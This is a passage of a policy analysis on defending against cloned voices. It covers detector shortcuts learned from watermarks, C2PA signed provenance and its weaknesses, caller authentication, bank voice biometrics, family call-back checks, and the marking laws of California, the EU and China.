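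Müller and Debus show that watermarks can also mislead ordinary detectors. They trained two copies of AASIST on ASVspoof 2019 in the same way, except that the fakes used to train one copy carried PerTh watermarks.

| Test | Trained on unmarked fakes | Trained on marked fakes |
|---|---|---|
| EER, marked fakes and unmarked real speech | 10.7% | 0.7% |
| Share of unmarked fakes missed | 37% | 80% |
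| Share of marked real speech flagged | 0.3% | 58% |

The second detector had learned to treat the watermark as a sign of synthesis. The watermark is a shortcut, like silence, but a safeguard introduced this one. A company that watermarks its synthetic speech by default and trains a paired detector on that speech could easily report an EER below 1%, even if the detector does poorly on unmarked fakes.

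At least one commercial detector has partly learned this shortcut. It flagged 4% of 100 real English recordings, and 13% after Müller and Debus added PerTh marks to them. The vendor confirmed that its training data included a lot of PerTh-marked speech. The detector caught nearly all the fakes in their test with or without a mark, so the shortcut did more to cause false alarms on real speech than to help attackers.

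As a simple remedy, Müller and Debus retrained AASIST on two copies of each clip, real and fake, one with the watermark and one without, so that the watermark no longer indicated which clips were fake. The EER on unmarked fakes fell from 31.2% to 14.4%, and adding a watermark to real speech changed the false positive rate by less than one percentage point. Voice companies that share speech with detector developers could help by supplying unmarked copies, or at least by naming the watermark.

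### What a missing mark means

A watermark can only catch fakes from generators that add it. If *c* is the share of fakes that carry a mark when they leave the generator, and *r* is the share of those marks that the decoder can still read, then:

**share of fakes caught = c × r**

Suppose half of the recordings a newsroom checks are fake, half of the fakes come from generators that add a mark, and the decoder can read 90% of the marks. The decoder would then catch 45% of the fakes. When it finds no mark, the chance that the recording is fake falls only from 50% to about 35%. Fraudsters who know about watermarks will choose a generator without one, which pushes *c* towards zero for the fakes that matter most. New legal duties to mark synthetic speech could raise *c* among companies that comply, but older open models will remain available without marks.

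The newsroom also needs the decoder that matches the recording's watermark. Gemini's check covers Google's AI and ElevenLabs has its own tool, but neither can probably read PerTh. Knott and colleagues propose a single tool that queries every developer's detector. This would suit watermarks better than classifiers, because false positives would accumulate much more slowly. If the bits were random, twenty decoders that each require at least 28 of 32 bits to match would together flag about one unmarked recording in 5,200.

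Such a tool could run a general detector on clips with no readable mark, as ElevenLabs' Audio Detector falls back on the old classifier. It should tell the user which method produced the result, because a match with a privately held watermark is strong evidence that a particular company's generator made the clip, while a classifier's positive result could be false. If neither method finds anything, the newsroom would need evidence other than the audio itself, such as a signed record of where the file came from.

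## Do signed recordings and caller authentication do better?

A newsroom that finds neither a watermark nor signs of synthesis in a recording can still check who vouches for it, and a person who answers a suspicious phone call can check who vouches for the caller. These checks don't depend on which generator an attacker uses, so a new voice model doesn't make them outdated. But they work only if someone trustworthy vouches for the recording or call and the proof reaches the listener.

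Checking whether a voice is synthetic and checking who vouches for it can also lead to conflicting conclusions. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects US consumers, points out that people with impaired speech can use cloning to communicate in their own voice. A perfect detector would flag such a caller, but a bank that identified the caller some other way could let them in. Conversely, if someone cuts a real interview to change its meaning, every word is still genuine, but a signed record of the edits would reveal the cut.

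### How a recording gets its signature

The main standard for signed provenance comes from C2PA, the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, an industry group. C2PA (2025) defines provenance as the facts about a file's history and stores them in a Content Credential, also called a manifest. C2PA (2026) sets out the rules in a technical specification, whose version 2.3 dates from January 2026. For a radio interview saved as a WAV file, signing works roughly like this:

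1. The recording software writes down statements about the file, such as the date, the device and any edits.
2. It calculates a hash of the audio, a short string of digits that changes if anyone alters even one sample.
3. It combines this hash with hashes of the statements and signs the result with a private key. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key, but only the holder of the private key can produce it.
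4. It adds a certificate that identifies the signer and embeds the finished manifest in the file.
5. If an editor later trims the interview in software that supports the standard, the software adds a new manifest that refers to the old one.

A listener's software checks the file by recalculating the hashes, verifying the signature and looking the signer up on a list of trusted signers. C2PA (2024) calls a manifest "well-formed" if it is complete and its hashes match, and "valid" only if the signer is also on one of the checker's trust lists. Anybody can make a well-formed manifest for a cloned voice, so the check depends heavily on the trust list.

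A valid manifest proves that a known signer made statements about the audio and that nobody has changed the audio since. The statements could still be false. A broadcaster that mistakes a clone for a real interview can sign it in good faith, and the manifest will pass every check.

A recording's date is easier to prove. According to C2PA's implementation guidance, a trusted time-stamp shows that a file and its manifest existed at a given moment, and a later signer can add one if the original device was offline. The time-stamp can rule out generators released after that moment. ElevenLabs launched v4 on 28 September 2026, so a customer using v4 can't have made a recording with a trusted time-stamp from August 2026, though the recording could still come from any earlier model.

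### What removes the signature?

A manifest is metadata, so a platform that strips metadata from uploads removes the manifest too. If the platform keeps the manifest but recompresses the audio, the hash no longer matches. The platform would have to check the old manifest and sign a new one that records the compression.

Re-recording signed audio, for example by playing an interview through a loudspeaker and recording it on a phone, creates a new file with no connection to the original manifest. A phone call has the same effect because it transmits the sound without the file.

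C2PA's guidance allows a publisher to keep manifests in an online repository, separate from the files they describe. A checker then has to find the right manifest from the sound alone, for example by reading an identifier from a watermark. The watermark has to survive whatever happened to the file, and the identifier has to be long enough to give each recording a different value. AudioSeal's 16-bit message can distinguish only 65,536 recordings, while 32 bits would be enough for about 4.3 billion.

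The other way is a fingerprint, a summary of the sound that stays similar after compression. The checker searches the repository for the closest match. Fingerprinting adds nothing to the audio, but the match can be wrong, so a person should compare the two recordings. The comparison also lets a journalist who finds the signed original hear what someone cut from the viral version.

If no manifest turns up, the checker learns very little as long as few people sign their recordings. Suppose half the recordings a newsroom checks are fake and no fake has a valid manifest. If a share *s* of the genuine recordings arrive with a valid one, then:

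**chance that a recording without a manifest is fake = 1 / (2 − s)**

A missing C2PA manifest raises the chance that a recording is fake from 50% to only 51% if 5% of genuine recordings are signed, but to 95% if 95% are signed. C2PA is an opt-in standard, and current use is probably much closer to 5% than to 95%.

As signing becomes more common, honest recordings without a signature will look more like forgeries. A whistleblower, for example, may have good reason to remove a manifest that reveals when, where and on whose device a recording was made. Newsrooms would need to keep accepting unsigned recordings and checking them in other ways.

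*Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (2026) warns that C2PA could mislead people who rely on it too early, and advises against relying on it yet for journalism, financial disclosures or legal evidence. That advice is sensible for anyone who might treat a valid manifest as proof, but it is a less persuasive reason for a newsroom to ignore a signature from a broadcaster it already trusts, since the alternative is often an anonymous file with no history.

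### Signing at the moment of capture

If a recording is first signed on an editor's computer, the listener has to trust everything that happened to the file before then. Capture-time signing closes this gap by putting the private key in the recording device. So far, it is mostly available in cameras. Irdeto's *Extending trust into live video with C2PA* (2026), a blog post from a media security company, mentions Google's Pixel 10, which adds provenance to photos, and a professional Sony video camera for journalists.

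An attacker who extracts the key from such a device can sign anything, and may be able to feed the device false data even without the key. In 2025 a photographer used a Nikon camera's multiple-exposure mode to make the camera sign a picture it had not taken. Nikon revoked the certificates it had issued.

A simpler attack on signed audio is to play a clone through a loudspeaker next to a signing recorder. The signature will be valid, because the device did record that sound at that time. The replay also makes the clone harder to detect, as it did for Neural Defend's detector. A recorder's signature is therefore good evidence that the audio wasn't edited later, but much weaker evidence that a person was speaking.

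### What became of the FTC's prize-winners?

One proposed remedy for this weakness came from the FTC's Voice Cloning Challenge, a competition for ways to protect consumers from cloned voices. The FTC announced four winners in April 2024. Three were individuals or small organisations, and they split $35,000. The fourth, Pindrop, received a recognition award without money because of its size.

- **OriginStory** checks at the moment of recording that a person is speaking. Sensors measure the sound together with signals from the speaker's throat and mouth, and the device adds the result to the audio as a type of watermark.
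- **DeFake** protects recordings before anyone clones them. It adds distortions that people can't hear but that make the voice harder to copy.
- **AI Detect**, from the company OmniSpeech, is a detector for apps and devices.
- **Pindrop's** entry is a detector that scores calls in two-second chunks.

OriginStory would make the loudspeaker attack much harder, because its sensors check for signals from a person's throat, which a loudspeaker doesn't produce. But the person talking needs a device with suitable sensors, and the watermark has to survive the call. DeFake, which WashU describes as the work of its computer scientist Ning Zhang, can't protect recordings that are already online, and one old video may be enough for a zero-shot cloner. DeFake's distortions also have to work on future cloners, just as detectors have to recognise speech from cloners they weren't trained on.

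Pindrop's *Liveness Detection for Audio Deepfake and Voice Clone Detection* reports an average EER of 4.02% on 17 benchmarks, compared with 36.32% for the best single system from ASVspoof 2019. The company trained its detector on audio from more than 120 generators, and some of the benchmarks were its own, so the comparison is better evidence of the value of newer data and methods than of how the detector would perform on an unfamiliar voice cloner.

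Pindrop has had the clearest commercial success since then. NVIDIA gave it early access to a voice cloner, and Amazon recommended it to customers when closing its own voice verification service. Visar Berisha, who led the OriginStory entry, later published the coverage debt argument. Berisha and colleagues recommend using detectors only to flag suspicious audio for further checks, alongside capture-time signing and other proofs. Berisha has an interest in this conclusion, although it rests on other researchers' test results. None of the three smaller entries appears to have become a standard feature of phones or calling apps.

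### What does a verified phone number prove?

STIR/SHAKEN is a pair of technical standards that phone companies in the United States and some other countries use against false caller IDs. It works as follows:

1. The caller's phone company considers what it knows about the customer and the number.
2. It creates a small digital token containing both phone numbers, the time and a rating, then signs the token and sends it with the call.
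3. The recipient's phone company checks the signature. It may then show that the number is verified, or use the rating to help decide whether to block the call.

An A rating means the company knows the customer and the customer has the right to use the number. B means it knows the customer but can't confirm that right. C means it only passed the call on, for example from a foreign network.

Caller authentication does not check the speaker's voice. A fraudster who rents a number legitimately, or a thief with a stolen phone, can get an A rating and then speak in anyone's voice. The token also travels only over internet-based connections, so a call that crosses older equipment can lose it.

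The system depends on honest ratings too. The Biden robocalls of January 2024 displayed the number of a former chair of New Hampshire's Democratic Party, who had nothing to do with them. Lingo Telecom, which put the calls on the network, had given them A ratings. A recipient whose phone showed the number as verified would have had more reason to believe the fake. Lingo later agreed to pay $1 million to settle the US communications regulator's case.

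Branded calling goes further by showing the caller's name and purpose before anyone answers. Goldstein and Sattar (2026) point out in *The voice fraud threat to banking* that it can't stop a deepfake once the call has connected. It mainly helps genuine businesses reach consumers, about 85% of whom no longer answer unknown numbers, according to surveys the paper cites.

### How do banks treat a customer's voice?

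Some banks still accept a customer's voice as proof of identity. In July 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a Federal Reserve conference that this was "a crazy thing to still be doing" and that AI had "fully defeated" it (Fortune, 2025).

Hong and colleagues trained three open-source voice cloners on 20 minutes of speech from each of 50 Mandarin speakers, then tried the clones on a speaker verification model set to admit only 0.01% of ordinary impostors. The model accepted 43.1% of the clones from one cloner, 56.2% from another and 82.7% from the third. "Fully defeated" is therefore too strong for this system, but it gives little protection against cloned voices. The researchers tested an academic model without a detector in front of it, so a bank's complete system could do better.

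NIST, the US standards agency, takes the strictest position. Its *Digital Identity Guidelines* (Temoshok, Fenton and colleagues, 2025) set out how US government services should authenticate their users. They permit face, fingerprint and iris checks alongside a physical device, but voice comparison "SHALL NOT be used". The rule doesn't bind private banks.

The guidelines also require a biometric system to admit no more than one in 10,000 impostors who make no attempt at imitation, the same 0.01% that Hong and colleagues used. For deliberate imitations, the guidelines recommend an acceptance rate below 7%. A voice system could appear secure because it easily meets the first standard, yet miss the second by a wide margin.

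Adding a detector helps if it recognises the cloning system. At the error rates of Hong and colleagues' detector, and assuming its errors are independent of the verifier's, between 0.4% and 0.7% of clones from familiar systems would pass both. With unfamiliar systems, between 11% and 21% would pass, and the detector would also reject about a quarter of genuine customers. A bank that accepts voices as proof of identity therefore still faces the problem of keeping its detector up to date.

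Banks still use voice checks, although several combine them with something else. In late November 2026, Lloyds Bank's *Voice ID* still let customers get into their accounts by entering their details and then saying "My voice is my password". The bank told customers that only they could do this because a voice is unique. Wells Fargo's *Voice Verification* used a voiceprint "in combination with other identifiable information". In June, Chase's *Security as unique as your voice* described how the bank creates a voiceprint during an ordinary service call and asks extra questions for some requests.

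American Banker's *Banks tighten ID checks as AI deepfakes get better* describes the same combination of voice with a PIN or security question. This is better than voice alone, but fraudsters often trick people into revealing their PINs. That leaves only the voice check, which would have stopped between 17% and 57% of clones in Hong and colleagues' test.

Amazon's withdrawal from voice biometrics is weaker evidence of a change than it seems. Biometric Update's *Amazon to end support for voice biometrics, recommends Pindrop* (2025) reports that Amazon stopped accepting new customers for its voice verification service in May 2025 and planned to end support a year later. A consultant quoted there blamed poor management and underinvestment rather than voice cloning.

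Voiceprints also raise a privacy problem, because a customer can replace a stolen password but not their voice. Lloyds asks for consent before recording a voiceprint and deletes it if the customer withdraws. At Chase, customers don't have to do anything to enrol, although they can choose to answer security questions instead.

### Keys that stay in the phone

A device-bound key is a secret number that a phone or security key creates and keeps in protected hardware. The bank stores only the matching public key. When the customer logs in, the bank sends a new random number, the customer unlocks the device with a fingerprint or PIN, and the device signs the random number with its secret key. The signature won't work for the next login because the bank will send a different number. No step uses the customer's voice, so even a perfect clone of it doesn't help an attacker.

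A fraudster posing as a bank can ask a customer to read aloud a code sent by text message, then enter it on the bank's real website. NIST therefore doesn't count any code that a person enters by hand as resistant to phishing, which tricks people into giving their credentials to an impostor. It also restricts codes sent over the phone network and requires services that use them to offer an alternative. WebAuthn, a web standard for device-bound keys, avoids the problem by tying each key to a website's address, so a fake site can't obtain a signature that works on the real one.

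This protection doesn't automatically extend to phone calls. Suppose a fraudster calls the bank in the customer's voice, and the bank sends an approval request to the customer's phone. An accomplice who is already on the phone with the customer, posing as the bank's fraud department, tells them to press "approve". The fraudster then gets in even though the key worked correctly. To prevent this, the bank could have customers start calls from inside its app, so that the call and the key belong to the same session. The approval screen should also state exactly what the customer is approving.

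Requiring a PIN to use the key reduces the risk from a stolen phone. NIST requires PINs to have at least four characters and allows at most ten wrong attempts in a row. A thief entering random guesses would have a one in 1,000 chance of guessing a four-digit PIN, and a one in 100,000 chance with the recommended six digits. The risk is higher if the thief watched the owner type the PIN.

Account recovery is often the weaker point. A fraudster with a cloned voice can call the bank, claim to have lost the phone and ask to register a new one. If the bank agrees based on the voice and a few personal details, the key adds almost no protection. Some systems avoid many recovery calls by copying keys to a customer's other devices through an online account, but an attacker who gets into that account may get the keys as well. Requiring a branch visit or a waiting period is safer, but it locks out honest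 customers for longer.

### Customers without the right equipment

Decision *DRN-5690207* from Britain's Financial Ombudsman Service concerns a NatWest customer who wanted to move just over £20,000 in March 2025. The bank had to send a passcode to a mobile phone before it could add the new payee. He had no mobile and couldn't visit a branch, so he couldn't make the transfer. Four weeks later, the bank made an exception for a £500 payment by calling his landline and setting up voice recognition. The voice check made telephone banking usable for him, and simply abolishing it would have left him worse off.

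Voice checks also exclude some genuine customers. In the Financial Ombudsman Service decision *DRN-6199715*, Santander's system failed to recognise a woman in April 2025, probably because of crackling on her landline. The bank replaced her voice check with a security code. Lloyds advises people who use a speech synthesiser not to enrol, because some synthesisers share the same voice.

Another customer complained that the voice system at first direct, part of HSBC, struggled with regional accents. In *DRN-5929733*, the Financial Ombudsman Service found no evidence of this and pointed to poor reception on the call. It also accepted the bank's use of the system, partly because a voice "cannot be guessed or imitated like a password or PIN". Hong and colleagues' results contradict the claim about imitation.

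Security questions are an imperfect fallback. An older woman in New Zealand lost access to online banking in August 2025 after failing her bank's questions, according to the Banking Ombudsman Scheme's *Verification questions breached no duty or obligation to customer* (2026). Although someone would have to pay for it, a cheap security key or a visit from bank staff might serve such customers better.

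### Calls between people who know each other

Even perfect bank security can't stop a real customer from sending money to a fraudster. *When your voice is no longer proof* (Seth, 2026) describes a 67-year-old man in Kolkata who got a call in an acquaintance's voice about a relative in hospital. He transferred 95,990 rupees in less than an hour, then contacted the real acquaintance, who had not called him.

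Seth advises people to stop the conversation and call back on a number they have already saved. This works because a fraudster can fake the number on an incoming call but usually can't control where an outgoing call goes. Santander uses the same method when it calls customers back on their registered number. Calling back fails if the victim uses a number the caller supplied, or if a criminal has taken over the real one. The call may also go unanswered. A relative in a real emergency may be unable to answer, and when Santander called back the woman with the crackling line in July 2025, her phone was off.

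Companies can require call-backs for large payments. In Italy, fraudsters apparently used a cloned voice of the defence minister, Guido Crosetto, to target business leaders. Police found and froze nearly €1 million, according to Reuters' *Italian police freeze cash from AI-voice scam that targeted business leaders* (2025). A call to the ministry's published number could have exposed the fraud. The rule would also cover written requests. Criminals took €95 million from the bank Fideuram through AI impersonation, according to McConvey's *Italian bank loses $108M to AI messaging fraud* (2026). If they did it mainly through messages, a voice detector would have had nothing to analyse.

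An agreed family phrase works when nobody answers the call-back. It should be random, since a fraudster can find a pet's name online. Even then, anyone who overhears the phrase can reuse it, and a skilled caller may talk a worried parent into saying it first. Nobody has tested call-backs and family phrases nearly as thoroughly as detectors, and it is hard to know how often people remember them under pressure.

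A challenge-response test requires no preparation. The listener asks the caller to do something that a voice cloner handles badly, such as whisper or clap while speaking. Mittal, Jakobsson and colleagues tested 20 such tasks with 100 speakers in *PITCH* (2025). On a difficult set of responses, people working alone told real voices from cloned ones with 72.6% accuracy, and a detector reached 87.7%. People who could see the detector's warning reached 84.5%, so they would have done slightly better by always following it.

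Those figures are too low to rely on when deciding whether to send money. The tasks may also stop working as generators improve. ElevenLabs' v3 can already whisper, sigh and laugh, although a fraudster would have to produce the right sound quickly enough during a live call. A challenge makes detection easier for a while, but unlike a call-back, it depends on what current generators can't do.

### Which defence suits which situation?

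For a bank or a family checking a call, the most useful evidence usually comes from outside the call. But someone checking a clip of a politician often has no one reliable to ask. The politician's office can confirm a speech it published, but it has a motive to deny an embarrassing leak. A signature from a broadcaster or a recording device would be more independent.

A court has more time and can demand more evidence, including the original file, the device and testimony from people who were there. In US federal courts, a witness who knows a speaker's voice can identify it by ear, which is poor protection against a good clone. A signature added when the audio is recorded, with a trusted time-stamp, would be better evidence that nobody edited the recording afterwards. Such evidence is especially valuable because detectors often miss edits of only a few words.

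| Situation | Detection | Watermark | Signed provenance | Authentication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank login by voice | Useful as an extra check. The bank needs a detector tested on its own calls, and the vendor must update it. | Little help, because a fraudster can choose a generator without one. | Little help, because a live call carries no signed file. | Best option. The customer needs a registered device, and the bank needs a safe recovery process. |
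| Call to a relative | Can prompt a second check. A phone maker or phone company must supply it, and the relative must act on the warning. | Little help, for the same reason as at a bank. | Little help. A verified number identifies a phone line, not a speaker. | Best option. The relative must hang up and call a saved number, and the family should agree on a phrase in advance. |
| Viral clip of a politician | Helps fact-checkers choose what to investigate. They need a tool tested on social media audio in the right language. | Strong evidence if present. The generator's developer must add it and let fact-checkers use the decoder. | Best for confirming a genuine recording. The recorder or broadcaster must sign it, and platforms must keep the manifest. | Limited. The politician's office can comment but may have a reason to lie. |
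| Recording offered in court | Weak on its own. An expert needs the original file and a tool that can find short edits. | Can link a clip to a generator. The developer must supply the decoder and its error rates, and the court must consider forgery. | Best against later editing. The person recording needs a secure device that signs at capture, and must keep the original. | Helps establish who took part. Witnesses must testify, or a phone company must supply call records. |

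## What do laws and release policies require, and would it show whether a detector keeps pace?

By December 2026, California, the European Union and China all require companies to mark synthetic speech. Such rules can also require companies to offer the public a tool that reads the marks. Recognising unmarked synthetic speech is a separate and harder task, and none of the three sets of rules clearly requires a voice developer to do it.

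### California's short-lived detector rule

California came closest to requiring developers to release detectors with their generators. The *California AI Transparency Act* (2024), passed as SB 942 and part of the state's Business and Professions Code, required the developer of any generator with more than a million monthly users to offer a free "AI detection tool". A 2025 amendment, AB 853, set the start date at 2 August 2026. The tool had to handle audio, images and video, but only had to assess whether the developer's own generator had created or altered a file. TechInformed's *California AI Transparency Act becomes operative* describes the tool as narrower than a general detector.

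That version lasted less than two months. On 30 September 2026 California enacted SB 1000, which took effect immediately and replaced the detection tool with a "disclosure verification tool" (full text in CalMatters, 2026). The tool must still be free, open to the public, able to check audio and callable by other software. The developer can also send users to a suitable third-party tool. The law sets no minimum accuracy and no deadline for covering a new model. Developers must collect feedback on how well the tool works and use relevant feedback when they improve it, but someone who uploads a suspicious clip rarely finds out whether the answer was right.

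SB 1000 also requires a hidden mark in synthetic speech, as far as technically feasible. The mark must be compatible with the tool and "permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove or tamper with". It must contain or link to the developer's name, the generator's version, the time and a unique identifier. A 16-bit message like AudioSeal's is far too short for this, so developers will need longer messages or metadata, both of which have drawbacks.

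The text is somewhat unclear about whether the tool must recognise a developer's speech after the mark is gone. The new name suggests that the tool only has to read marks. The Center for AI and Digital Policy, which supported the bill, described the change as a shift from "passive detection to active and embedded disclosure", according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1000* (2026).

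If this law had applied in 2025, ElevenLabs would probably have broken the marking rule by releasing v3 without a watermark, because speech watermarks already existed. The penalty is $5,000 per violation, and each day counts separately. At one violation a day, ElevenLabs would have owed about $1.9 million for the v3 gap. But if v3 had carried a working watermark, ElevenLabs could probably have left its classifier unreliable on v3 without breaking any rule.

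### Open models and phone calls under California's law

SB 1000 removed the million-user threshold. The law now covers anyone who produces a generator that is publicly accessible in California (Morrison Foerster, *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements*, 2026). That appears to include one-person open-source projects like Tortoise.

If a developer learns that an identifiable licensee has modified a generator so that it no longer complies, the developer has 72 hours to end the licence or notify the licensee, but doesn't have to look for such changes. From 1 January 2027, websites that offer models for download must not knowingly host a generator that doesn't place the required marks. This could make unmarked voice cloners harder to find, but it won't affect copies that people already have. It is unclear how the rule applies to a model like Chatterbox, which marks its speech by default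 but lets users turn the mark off.

On the same date, large social media and file-sharing platforms must start checking uploads for provenance data in a standard format, and must not knowingly strip it. This addresses one of the main weaknesses of signed recordings. But the California Business and Professions Code doesn't count telecommunications services as platforms, so phone companies don't have to preserve the data. From 2028, makers of new recording devices, including voice recorders, must let users add a hidden record of the device and time.

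The Governor of California's *California’s nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (2026) also announces a ban on deleting digital watermarks. The ban may deter companies that sell removal tools, but a person already committing fraud has little reason to worry about it.

### Europe's mark and its optional detector

Article 50(2) of the EU AI Act requires providers of systems that generate audio, images, video or text to mark the output in a machine-readable way so that others can detect it as artificial. The Act's transparency duties began to apply on 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026). The Digital Omnibus, an amendment to the Act, gave providers of generators already on the market until 2 December 2026 to comply with the marking duty.

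The Act doesn't explain how to build a detection tool, but a voluntary code of practice, *CoP Transparency of AI generated content* (2026), gives some of the detail. Its contents list separates "detection mechanisms for markings" from a "forensic detection mechanism", which looks for signs of synthesis in the content itself. The forensic mechanism is optional, so a company can sign the code and follow every compulsory measure without building a classifier for its own voices.

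Dino Pedreschi, who co-wrote the 2023 proposal to make detectors compulsory, was one of the chairs of the working group on these measures, and the code adopts part of that proposal. The *Informative Note* from PLMJ, a Portuguese law firm, explains that signatories must give users a detection tool, normally free of charge, and present the results clearly. Because users may not know which company's tool to use, signatories must also make their tools work together by 2 February 2027, according to IPTC, a standards body for news media. They could use a common system that passes each query to the right tool, or a public marker in the file that shows which tool to try.

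The Act requires marking to be effective, reliable, robust and interoperable as far as technically feasible. IPTC says no current technique meets all four criteria. Nemecek and colleagues say the code leaves providers to test with their own methods until common benchmarks exist, so two companies could each call their watermark "robust" after testing against quite different edits. Tech Policy Press' *The EU's AI Transparency Code of Practice Explained* notes that signing the code doesn't guarantee compliance, because national authorities still decide whether a provider has met the legal duty.

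Article 50 also applies to open-source systems. But according to Tech Policy Press, it binds only the providers of AI systems, while providers of the underlying models can sign the code of practice voluntarily. Someone who publishes only a voice model's weights may therefore not have to mark the model's output, while a company that builds an app on those weights does.

### China's labels

China's Measures for Labelling AI-Generated Synthetic Content took effect on 1 September 2025. They require online services to add two kinds of label to synthetic speech that could mislead people. One is audible, such as a spoken notice or a recognisable sound pattern at the beginning or end. The other is hidden in the file's metadata. The measures encourage watermarks but don't require them.

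China's rules go further than California's or the EU's by giving platforms a role when a file's metadata is missing. If a platform finds other traces of synthesis in the file, it must tell users that the file is suspected to be synthetic. This is close to requiring platforms to act on a general detector's results, but the rules set no error rate for that judgement. The duty also falls on the platform, which may know nothing about the generator. Nemecek and colleagues describe China's earlier rules on synthetic media as more directive than Western ones because they mandate audits, but call enforcement uneven.

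| Duty | California | European Union | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mark synthetic speech | Yes, with a hidden mark | Yes, in machine-readable form | Yes, with audible and metadata labels |
| Offer the public a tool that reads the mark | Yes, free of charge | Only in the voluntary code | No |
| Detect unmarked speech | Apparently not | Optional in the voluntary code | Platforms must label suspected fakes |
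| Meet a stated error rate | No | No | No |

### What companies promise voluntarily

Some voice companies have taken steps that no law requires. Meta withheld Voicebox, and NVIDIA gave Pindrop early access to Magpie. Early access is closer to the 2023 proposal than anything in the three sets of rules, because a detector can then be ready when the generator launches.

Google, ElevenLabs and Resemble AI all watermark speech and offer some way to check a clip, but none appears to have promised that a detector will reach a particular error rate before a new model goes on sale.

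A company can also limit its marking to places where the law requires it. Nemecek and colleagues report that the watermark OpenAI deployed in 2026 is "EU-only or opt-in". If voice companies did the same, a journalist who doesn't know where a clip came from could infer even less from the absence of a mark.

Consent checks are meant to prevent misuse before there is anything to detect. Consumer Reports, a US consumer organisation, found in 2025 that four of six voice-cloning services let its researchers clone a voice once they had ticked a box or made a similar declaration. A stronger check requires the speaker to read aloud a sentence chosen by the company, then compares that recording with the voice to be cloned. This can stop an opportunist from misusing one service, but anyone can download an open voice cloner that has no such check.

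### What should a developer have to publish?

Nemecek and colleagues want watermark developers to report detection accuracy, false positive rates and robustness under a defined set of edits. A classifier released with a voice model needs the same figures, and past failures of voice detectors suggest how to make those figures informative.

The developer should first set a low false positive rate, then report the share of fakes that the detector misses at that setting. ElevenLabs instead gives precision and recall, so a buyer can't tell how many real clips the classifier would flag. Showing that the rate is low takes many real recordings. If *p* is the true false positive rate, the chance that a detector flags none of *n* independent real recordings is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when *n* is about 3/*p*.

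| False positive rate to rule out | Real recordings needed, with none flagged |
|---|---|
| 1% | About 300 |
| 0.1% | About 3,000 |
| 0.01% | About 30,000 |

NPR's test had about 42 real clips, so a perfect score on them would only have shown that the false-alarm rate was below about 7%. A bank that wants half its alarms to be right when one call in 10,000 is a clone would need a detector with a perfect score on 30,000 real clips. The clips should also come from many speakers, since a thousand clips of one person provide much less evidence than a thousand clips of different people.

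Results need to cover the audio that people will check, including phone calls, compressed social media clips, music, and speech replayed through a loudspeaker. The developer should report results for each type separately, because an average would hide a weakness like the one Neural Defend's detector has with replayed clones.

The table should also have a separate row for each version of the generator. Old versions should stay in the table after an update, because their clips remain online and retraining can make a detector worse at recognizing them. A detector's developer should report results on other companies' generators, or state plainly that the tool covers only the developer's own.

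The figure that would most directly show whether a detector keeps pace is the delay in covering a new version:

**coverage delay = date the tool first meets its published error rates on the new version − date the public can first use that version**

For v3 speech from free users, the delay lasted at least a year, until the watermark ended it. The delay is zero or less if the tool is ready at launch. A regulator could require that for a developer's own generators without knowing how the detector works. A detector meant for other people's generators will nearly always have a positive delay, and publishing that delay would let customers compare vendors.

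### Who should run the tests?

A developer who chooses the clips, edits and threshold can make almost any detector look good, so Nemecek and colleagues want outsiders to test detectors. They cite cryptographic products, which accredited private laboratories test before NIST validates the results, and similar arrangements for medical devices. Testers would need access to a detector, key or similar interface, but not full access to the model. Outside testing would improve on the Podonos benchmark, where companies run their own detectors.

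Regulators can't require a pass mark until there is a benchmark to test against. In its AI Action Plan, the US government asks NIST to develop an existing deepfake evaluation programme into a guideline and a voluntary benchmark. Audio will probably need its own pass mark. In a small experiment by Nemecek and colleagues, watermarks in images and videos survived 19 of 20 routine edits, while those in text and audio survived one of 20.

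A certificate would also have to expire. An outside test of ElevenLabs' classifier in May 2025 could have been accurate then and misleading a month later, when the company released v3. The simplest rule would be for a certificate to list the generator versions tested and cover only those. For a general detector, testers could keep a private set of new generators and rerun the test every few months.

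### Why developers object

The burden of testing is a reasonable concern now that California's law reaches very small developers. A volunteer can't assemble 30,000 consented recordings for every release. Shared test data would help, as would being able to use someone else's tool. TechNet, a technology industry group, raised a separate concern in its comments on SB 1000, objecting that model developers would have to police their customers and asking for an exemption for sales to businesses. The final text at least frees developers from having to monitor licensees.

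Nemecek and colleagues argue that a company that adopts strong marking early may lose users to rivals with unmarked voices. A rule that applies to everyone in the market removes much of that disadvantage, except against rivals who ignore the rule.

Secrecy is harder to deal with, because attackers can practise on a public tool and could use a detailed table of results to choose which edit to try first. SB 1000 allows reasonable limits on access to prevent malicious use, which should leave room for a daily limit on queries. But it also forbids developers from demanding personal information beyond what is strictly necessary, so requiring an account could be open to challenge. To show customers how badly the tool can fail while giving attackers less help, a developer could give auditors the full results and publish only the worst figure for phone calls and the worst for social media.

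Privacy rules can also slow a detector's improvement. Clips that users upload are some of the best examples of what a detector misses, but they contain people's voices. SB 1000 bars developers from using personal information in them beyond what the law strictly requires. TechNet complained that an earlier draft relied too heavily on user feedback and restricted the operational data that developers need to improve their tools. The law's only exception for users who opt in covers contacting them. Letting developers keep a clip with the user's permission would be an obvious compromise.

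State senator Josh Becker, who wrote SB 1000, argued that visible labels imply that unlabelled content is authentic, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. A verification tool can give the same false assurance when it finds no mark. It should report "no mark from this company found" instead of "not AI-generated", and name the versions it can't recognise.

A correct positive result can also mislead. Disability Rights California warned the committee that people with conditions such as ALS use AI voices in place of natural speech, and that a mark could make their own words look fake and reveal their disability. California has exempted systems designed mainly as assistive technology until 2029. After that, the hidden mark will have to identify them as assistive technology.
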